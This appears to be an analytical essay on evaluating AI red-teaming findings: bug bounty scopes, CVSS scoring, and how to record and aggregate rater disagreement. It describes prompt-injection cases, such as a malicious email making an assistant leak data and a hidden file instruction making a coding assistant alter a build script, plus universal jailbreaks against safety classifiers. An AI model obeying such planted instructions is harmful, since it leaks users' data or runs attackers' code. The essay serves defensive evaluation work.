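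Suppose a finder and a vendor each run the same attack ten times and count it as working if it succeeds at least five times. If the attack's true success rate is 50%, they will reach opposite verdicts almost half the time by chance alone. If the true rate is 70%, the probability falls to about 9%. A finder and vendor with conflicting results should probably run the attack more times before they argue about definitions.

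### What companies pay for

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that create real risks of abuse or harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or take a harmful action, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time.

A minimum success rate screens out flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger when an attacker can reach many people. A malicious email that hijacks one assistant in ten would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold, yet it would hijack about 100 assistants if sent to 1,000 users. The vendor can reasonably call such an attack unreliable even though the finder has good reason to call it serious.

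The main AI companies agree fairly well that they should pay for prompt injection that harms someone else. They differ more over jailbreaks:

| Company | Jailbreaks | Harmful content by itself | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only in private campaigns | Not without a demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Yes, if it reliably hijacks a victim's agent |
| Anthropic | Yes, in a separate programme for universal jailbreaks about biological threats | Outside the security bounty | Outside the jailbreak programme |
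| Google | No | No | Yes, if it causes a harmful action or data theft |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No, if the result is only harmful content or affects only the attacker | No | Yes, if it affects another user's security |

Google's bug bounty rules show how terminology can create an apparent disagreement. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two prompt injections as examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The accounts are compatible if the exclusion covers only prompt injections that change what the model writes and do nothing else. Google wants people to report those too, but doesn't think a reward programme is the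 right way to handle them. Someone who read only that prompt injections were out of scope might never report an attack like the one on Google Home.

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty and asks people to email them instead. A separate programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. The jailbreak has to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of safety filters, and extract detailed answers to harmful questions about biology. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale.

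OpenAI has run similar campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open to applicants from April to June, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all five of its biology safety questions without triggering moderation. A prompt that reliably got four answers would not have qualified, though OpenAI could choose to pay something for it. Under Anthropic's sliding scale, a comparable partial success might earn a substantial amount. Most jailbreaks would earn nothing from either company, though both evidently take jailbreaks seriously.

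Several vendors also consider whether a harmful answer gives anyone new information. Google (2023) put answers to harmful questions out of scope if the same information was already online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information people could easily find with a search engine, and Microsoft considers content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm only if it reveals information not readily available to the public. These companies would probably treat bomb instructions that anyone could look up as out of scope, even if obtaining them showed that a safeguard was brittle.

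The scope of a bounty program also reflects how a company wants to spend its money and its engineers' time. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* generally doesn't reward types of vulnerability for which the company is already working on a broad fix. OpenAI may pay for harmful flaws outside its listed categories if it can take specific steps to correct them. A real and dangerous weakness can fail such tests, so being ineligible for a bounty is weak evidence that a finding is unimportant.

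Payment can also depend on how the vendor classifies a finding. Microsoft's standard maximum award for a high-quality report of critical severity is $8,000 for "inference manipulation" (which includes prompt injection), $12,000 for information disclosure, and $30,000 for code injection. A report that qualifies for more than one category receives the highest award. If a prompt injection steals data or runs code, the finder therefore has a financial reason to report it as information disclosure or code injection, while the vendor could save money by classifying it as inference manipulation.

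### Severity scores

After a vendor accepts a flaw, it still has to decide how urgent the repair is. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 is no longer the newest, but its arithmetic is easy to follow. Raters answer questions about how someone can carry out the attack and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability. The system converts each answer to a fixed number. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula is

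impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. AV describes where the attacker must be, AC how complex the attack is, PR what privileges the attacker needs, and UI whether a user has to do something. If there is no loss of any kind, the score is 0.

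Take the company email assistant again, and suppose that a malicious message makes it send private data to a stranger. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), and the attacker changes and disables nothing, so impact is about 3.6. The attacker works over the internet (0.85) and needs no account (0.85). If the attack is also simple (0.77) and needs no help from the user (0.85), exploitability is about 3.9 and the score is 7.5. Other answers are defensible, though:

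| Judgment about the same attack | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, no user action | 7.5 | High |
| Simple, user action needed | 6.5 | Medium |
| Complex, no user action | 5.9 | Medium |
| Complex, user action needed | 5.3 | Medium |
| Simple, no user action, damage spreads to another component | 8.6 | High |

AI systems make these questions harder. If the user asked the assistant to go through the inbox, one rater could count that request as a user action while another treats it as normal operation. If the model obeys the hidden instruction only one time in five, one rater could call the attack complex because its success depends on something the attacker can't control, while another could call it simple because the attacker only has to send five emails. Raters might also disagree over whether the assistant and the mailbox are one component, and the answer changes the scoring formula.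 Two careful raters could easily score this attack 5.3 and 8.6.

Security professionals rate vulnerabilities inconsistently even in conventional software. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some of the metrics inconsistently for common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 of the participants, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than they had in the first survey. Some of the disagreement between experts therefore probably arises because each expert's own ratings vary. Most participants knew about the system's problems and still found it useful.

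Two people can also agree on a final score while picturing different attacks. CoSnitch's 8.8 would fall in the high band of CVSS. Under version 3.1, an attack that causes severe damage of all three kinds scores 8.8 if the attacker needs no account but the victim has to do something, or if the attacker needs an ordinary account and the victim doesn't have to do anything. People comparing scores should therefore compare their answers to the individual questions as well.

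AI-specific scales include factors that CVSS leaves out. Adversa AI, an AI security company, describes one called AIVSS, which combines ordinary base metrics with metrics for AI systems and for impact, including harm to safety. It then adjusts the score for how developed the attack is and whether a remedy exists, producing a number from 0 to 10, as CVSS does. This could help raters score a therapy chatbot that endangers its users without leaking any data, since CVSS has no direct measure of that harm. But raters may also disagree about each added factor. Before relying on AIVSS, a red team would need to know how closely independent raters agree on the same AI findings, and whether they give the same scores a few months later.

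Microsoft's classification needs fewer judgments because it uses categories instead of a formula. It rates attacks that extract information from a model mostly by how confidential the information is. Reconstructing a record from the training data is "Important" if the data was confidential, "Moderate" if it was for general business use and "Low" if it was public. But the labels don't always match those of CVSS. An email attack that steals another user's data without a click is "Critical" under Microsoft's rules, while the simplest version in the table above scores 7.5 in CVSS, which is "High".

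Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating. It decides only whether a report is in scope, considering how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. This avoids rating a hateful joke and advice on building a weapon on the same scale, but engineers who receive both reports still have to choose which to deal with first.

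## Recording disagreement and using it in decisions

A red team's final severity score, like Microsoft's 8.8 for CoSnitch, doesn't show the judgments behind it. Suppose five raters score a finding 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the report lists it as a 2. An engineer who reads the report can't tell whether the two raters who scored it highest saw a danger that the others missed, misread the rubric or had a different kind of user in mind. The engineer would need to fix a missed danger, but if the raters misread the rubric, the finding only needs a new rating.

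### What to write down

Take a coding assistant that reads a text file containing a hidden instruction. The assistant follows the instruction and changes one line in the script that builds the company's software. A useful record of this finding would have nine fields:

| Field | Entry for this finding | Disagreement it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can add a text file and wants to run code on the company's machines | Raters imagined different attackers or victims |
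| Success criterion | The assistant edits a file because of the hidden instruction | One rater judged compliance and another judged harm |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, cutoff of 3 out of 5 | Two judges or two cutoffs gave different verdicts |
| Attempts | 20 tries, 6 successes | One tester saw the attack work and another didn't |
| Scores | 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 | A single figure hides a split |
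| Reasons | A sentence or two from each rater | Raters read the rule differently or weighed harms differently |
| Confidence | Sure, fairly sure or guessing | Some scores are guesses |
| Relevant expertise | Raters A and B maintain build scripts | Some raters couldn't recognize the danger |
| Remaining dissent | Who still disagrees after adjudication, and why | The verdict depends on a value judgment or on missing evidence |

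Recording most of this takes little extra work, because the team already has the information when it files the finding. The format combines practices from several studies, and nobody seems to have tested whether teams that use all of it make better decisions. The evidence that the individual fields matter is stronger.

The number of attempts matters because, if the attack's true success rate is 30%, a colleague who tries it five times has a 17% chance of never seeing it work.

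The exact question also affects the score. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), about 79% of the people who rated AI-generated images gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and about 11% did the reverse. So a severity of 4 is hard to interpret without a record of whose harm the raters were scoring.

"Labelled by a language model" is too vague for the judge field. Oesterling and colleagues had several language models label replies from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each pair of models, even those from the same family, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

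Scoring also needs rules. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate how harmful models' replies were, and excluded each person's ratings of replies to their own prompts. It also coded refusals as 0, separate from 1, which meant "not at all harmful". For one of the four models, more than half of the disagreements were between a 0 and a 1. Those raters disagreed about whether the model had refused, which has no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

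Raters should also save their scores before they discuss them. In Wan and colleagues' literature review, two people each coded half of the papers and then checked all the codes together, so the team couldn't report how well the two coders had agreed.

Confidence and expertise need separate fields because a rater can be confident but wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people without technical knowledge may respond to a text's wording when they rate its danger. As evidence, it cites prompts in the PluriHarms data that had the same meaning but received ratings up to 100 points apart. This evidence may be weaker than it sounds, because PluriHarms deliberately includes versions of each prompt written at different levels of harm. If the compared prompts were such versions, some of the gap would be reasonable. Showing raters differently worded versions of the same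 request and comparing their scores with an expert's, as the paper suggests, is still a good check.

### One finding under several rules

Suppose the team escalates any finding that reaches severity 3. The five scores for the build script then lead to opposite decisions under common aggregation rules:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | Reject |
| Median | 2 | Reject |
| Majority of raters give 3 or more | 2 of 5 | Reject |
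| At least two raters give 4 or more | 2 of 5 | Escalate |
| Worst case (highest score) | 5 | Escalate |
| Mean of the raters with relevant expertise | 4.5 | Escalate |

A one-point change by one rater would have reversed all three rejections. If one of the raters who gave a 2 had given a 3, the mean and median would both have been 3, and three of the five raters would have reached the cutoff.

The two high scores came from the only people who maintain build scripts. They know that the script runs whenever a developer builds the software, so the changed line could run an attacker's code on many machines. The other three saw a small edit to an unfamiliar file, so their low scores are weak evidence that the edit is harmless.

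If the team compromises by giving experts more weight, its choice of weight can decide the result. Here the mean reaches 3 once each expert's score counts one and a third times as much as anyone else's. A weight of 1.5 would therefore raise the mean past 3, unlike a weight of 1.2, and the team would struggle to justify choosing one over the other. It would do better to read the experts' reasons, which include a factual claim about what happens when someone builds the software. The team can check that claim on an isolated machine.

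Some expert claims are harder to check. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, each of four raters gave the highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own experience of disability. The raters may have recognized harms that the others missed, or familiar harms may have felt worse to them. The scores fit both explanations, so the team would again need the raters' reasons to tell which is right.

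Under a worst-case rule, one expert's high score (4 or 5) is enough to escalate an output, but false alarms become more common as the panel grows. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving a harmless output a high score, a panel of five will escalate 23% of harmless outputs and a panel of 20 will escalate 64%. Requiring two high scores cuts the rate for five raters to about 2%. That rule would also have caught the build script, but only because the panel happened to include two people who understood it.

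### Matching the rule to the decision

Triage means deciding which findings to examine first. An unnecessary check may take an hour, but a missed flaw can do far more harm, so the team can use a sensitive rule, such as escalating a finding if two raters, or one with relevant expertise, score it highly.

Differences in strictness matter less for ordering the rest of the queue than they seem to. The four raters in *DisaBench* had median harm scores ranging from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). A team can allow for strictness by comparing each score with that rater's usual score, but this adjustment won't settle individual cases. When the raters labelled model responses as harmful or safe, they disagreed on 143 of 525, and their average kappa was only 0.31.

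A release decision needs a different rule, because a mistake may be hard to undo. Averaging the scores works badly here, since three raters who don't understand a danger can outweigh two who do. Majority votes have a similar weakness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) summarizes earlier research which argued that the majority can be systematically wrong when a statement targets a group that is a minority among the raters. For severe and irreversible harms, it would be better to let one credible high score block the release until someone has tried to reproduce the attack and answered the rater's reasons. If the dispute turns out to be about values, a named person should make the decision and sign it.

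Developers who use the ratings to train a model can keep more of the disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany on 1,761 replies to gender-related prompts. Each reply had about three raters. The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score how toxic the trained models' answers were:

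| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, uncombined | −0.242 |
| Average for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's score for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues concluded that disagreement carries useful information and that keeping it made the models safer, but their results support a narrower claim. Averaging worked about as well as keeping all the scores, even though it removes the individual ones. Discarding how far apart the raters were, or discarding the disputed replies altogether, seems to have hurt safety. With the build-script scores, for example, the average rounds to 3, while the most common score is 2.

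The sets also differed in size, and the paper describes no control for this. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, so the full-agreement set would have had only about 260 replies, and its poor result may have come mostly from a lack of data. Averaging is a sensible default for training, but a developer should store the original ratings in case a later team wants to combine them differently.

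Later teams may well want new labels too. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset, and the labels on 27.5% of them switched between safe and harmful. That share is high partly because the researchers had selected prompts that a safety classifier got wrong, many of them borderline.

A published score should combine individual scores by a rule that outsiders can repeat, such as a median or a majority vote at a stated cutoff. The publisher should also report the spread of the individual scores and whether another reasonable rule would change the conclusion. Few safety tests report anything close to this much detail. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

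Yu and colleagues also suggest allowing for how often people make each kind of harmful request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper's example is a good reason to publish the inputs. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 0.79% of real requests, so the formula gives about 0.15%, but the paper prints 1.15%. For sexual content, the formula gives about 0.9%, but the paper prints 0.12%. The printed results therefore rank violence and extremism as the more frequent problem, when by the formula it is sexual content. Readers can find the mistake only because the paper includes the refusal rates and the shares.

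### Matched raters and arbitration

Google made an early attempt to build disagreement into the red-teaming process. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a January 2024 exercise in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break rules in 8,360 conversations. Each attacker's instructions specified a rule, a way of using the chatbot and how aggressive to be. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target.

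Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and gave their reasons. They could also tick a box if they weren't sure. The organisers matched most raters to the content, so that medical professionals judged medical conversations, for instance, and Black women judged attacks on Black women. If the two raters' scores were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations before giving a third score, and the record included all three scores.

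Matching had a modest measured effect:

| Rule | Flagged by members of the targeted group | Flagged by other raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

For the two rules together, the paper gives rates of 45% and 30% in its text but 45% and 39% in its table. The larger gap can't be right if other raters flagged 41% under each rule, since a combined rate can't be lower than both individual rates. Most conversations also had raters from only one group, so the two groups mostly judged different material.

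The raters' explanations are more informative than their flag rates, because a higher rate doesn't prove that the matched raters were more accurate. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Other raters seemed more likely to object when the user said something hateful and the chatbot failed to challenge it. A team that used only one kind of rater would probably miss some of the other kind's concerns.

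The evidence for arbitration consists of examples. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, and often identified the word that had caused the dispute, which helps whoever has to rewrite the rule. Several disputes, for example, were over whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. The researchers reported agreement across the raters (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50), but they didn't measure whether arbitration made the labels more reliable. They could have done so by giving the same disputes to a second arbitrator.

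The detailed instructions did steer the attackers' choice of topic. In a comparison of samples, about 25% of these conversations fell into a cluster on gender and race bias, mainly about women, compared with 4% in Anthropic's earlier exercise and 1% in a public one at DEF CON. Steering the topic is useful to a team with a specific question, but this comparison doesn't show that the attackers found more flaws. Matching the attackers to the targeted group had no clear benefit. Matched attackers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other attackers.

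### Predicting the missing raters

A team can't always recruit someone from every affected group, so researchers have tried to predict what absent raters would say. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that identifies the group a statement targets and predicts how its members would rate the statement. Its predictions of the group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on average, an error 22% smaller than a baseline model's. For individual members' ratings, the error was 0.73 points, an improvement of 18%. The model did best when it had both the raters' demographics and their answers about their experiences online.

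Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to predict individuals' ratings of the PluriHarms prompts. They gave it a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points on the 100-point scale. When the examples used everyone's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 points without any examples. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4.1 learning whether a person tends to give high or low ratings, which is much easier than learning what that person objects to.

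The measured benefits of these methods are in prediction, and neither study tested whether a red team that used the predictions made better decisions. An error of about 20 points is also too large to settle a borderline finding, and few raters will want to score 100 prompts beforehand. Some models refused to make some of the predictions, including Claude Opus 4, which refused about 15% of them.

The most promising use of predicted ratings is probably to decide whom to ask. If a model predicts that members of a targeted group would rate an output much more harshly than the current panel did, the team could recruit a few members of that group to check. This is only a proposal. The team should record predicted scores separately from real ones.

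### Public exercises and written guidance

Public red teaming brings in more people at the attack stage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in 2024. The first, a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for the second exercise, which tested office software at a security conference. The third, with a Singaporean government agency, tested for bias across nine countries and languages.

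The paper argues that such exercises draw on local knowledge that an in-house team lacks. This is plausible, particularly for bias in languages that few of a developer's staff speak, and the Singapore exercise produced data for new tests. But the paper reports no measured improvement over an in-house team. Choosing the highest scorers for the next round could also reduce the variety the organisers wanted, because it would leave out people who are good at finding harms the scoring didn't reward.

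Participants in the security conference exercise also assessed NIST AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI, as a framework for red teaming. They used it to organize risks and remedies. A shared list of risks helps teams compare what they looked for, but it doesn't explain why two raters disagreed about an output.

After a workshop in December 2024, CSET suggested that a standards body such as NIST collect and publish best practices for AI testing. The most specific advice on judges comes from researchers. Wan and colleagues recommend that studies do the following:

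- state the criterion, including how much it depends on compliance and how much on consequences
- check the judge against a small set of human labels, and note the labellers' relevant expertise
- report the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff
- consider reporting results under more than one judge

This covers much of the record proposed above but leaves out each rater's score and any dissent that remains after review. A team that also follows ISO standards, the rules of the testing group MLCommons or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have to check the fields against each document's requirements.

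Guidance should also ask red teams to list the risks they didn't test. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety tests, and only 72 included a statement of which risks were left out. This list would help later readers tell whether two red teams actually disagree or just tested different things.

### Objections

Five scores and a dissent can inform a release decision even though the decision itself is yes or no. The reasons behind them may also suggest a third option. In the build-script case, the company could release the assistant but require a person to approve any change to a script. Some managers will still ask why they need so much detail. Weidinger and colleagues, who partly agree, added an arbitrator because red teaming has to end in clear safety recommendations, even if researchers in other fields can leave a disagreement open.

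Adding raters costs money. In the Google exercise, people spent 1,614 hours attacking the chatbot and 1,622 hours rating the conversations. Rating took about 12 minutes per conversation, including two ratings and occasional arbitration.

Studies conflict on how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading ratings across items worked better, in all 15 budgets it simulated. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that rating fewer items up to 100 times each could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator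 Modeling* (2026) also found that, by one measure, the best number of raters per item in the DICES data rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked each rater's habits across items.

The studies conflict less than they seem to because they had different purposes. One rating per item can be enough to produce a stable ranking of systems. The studies that favour many ratings were meant to establish whether a result would hold with other raters, which one rating per item can't show. A red team has another purpose, since it has to decide about individual findings.

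A red team can probably get most of the benefit of extra raters by giving every serious finding two raters and adding more only where they disagree. In three datasets of conversations labelled for emotion, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* found that a second additional rating improved predictions of the panel's views only 32% to 38% as much as the first. However, two raters who share a blind spot will agree, so the finding won't get a third rater. Occasionally adding a rater to findings where the first two agree would show how often this happens.

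Adding raters also exposes more people to disturbing material. Weidinger and colleagues included rest breaks, let participants opt out of tasks, and paid by time so nobody had a reason to rush. These are reasonable precautions, though the paper has no figures on whether they reduced distress. Software can remove obvious refusals before people read them, which reduces the workload but may hide failures that it mistakes for refusals. For the worst material, two willing specialists who write down their reasons are probably more useful than ten members of the public.

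A company can use recorded dissent to dismiss a finding, which is the hardest objection to recording it. A manager who wants to release the coding assistant could quote the rater who gave the build script a 1. The managers who stopped the weather-forecasting test would presumably have welcomed a score like that. But leaving out the individual scores wouldn't have protected the build script finding, because the majority was against it. The report would have listed it as a 2, and readers wouldn't have known that both people who understood build scripts were alarmed.

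Two precautions would make this kind of misuse harder, although nobody seems to have tested either. The team can choose its escalation rule before anyone sees the scores, so a manager can't pick whichever average gives the convenient answer. It can also require anyone who closes a disputed finding to answer the strongest argument for keeping it open. For the build script, the manager would have to write down why an outsider's code wouldn't run on the developers' machines, or why the company accepts the risk that it might.
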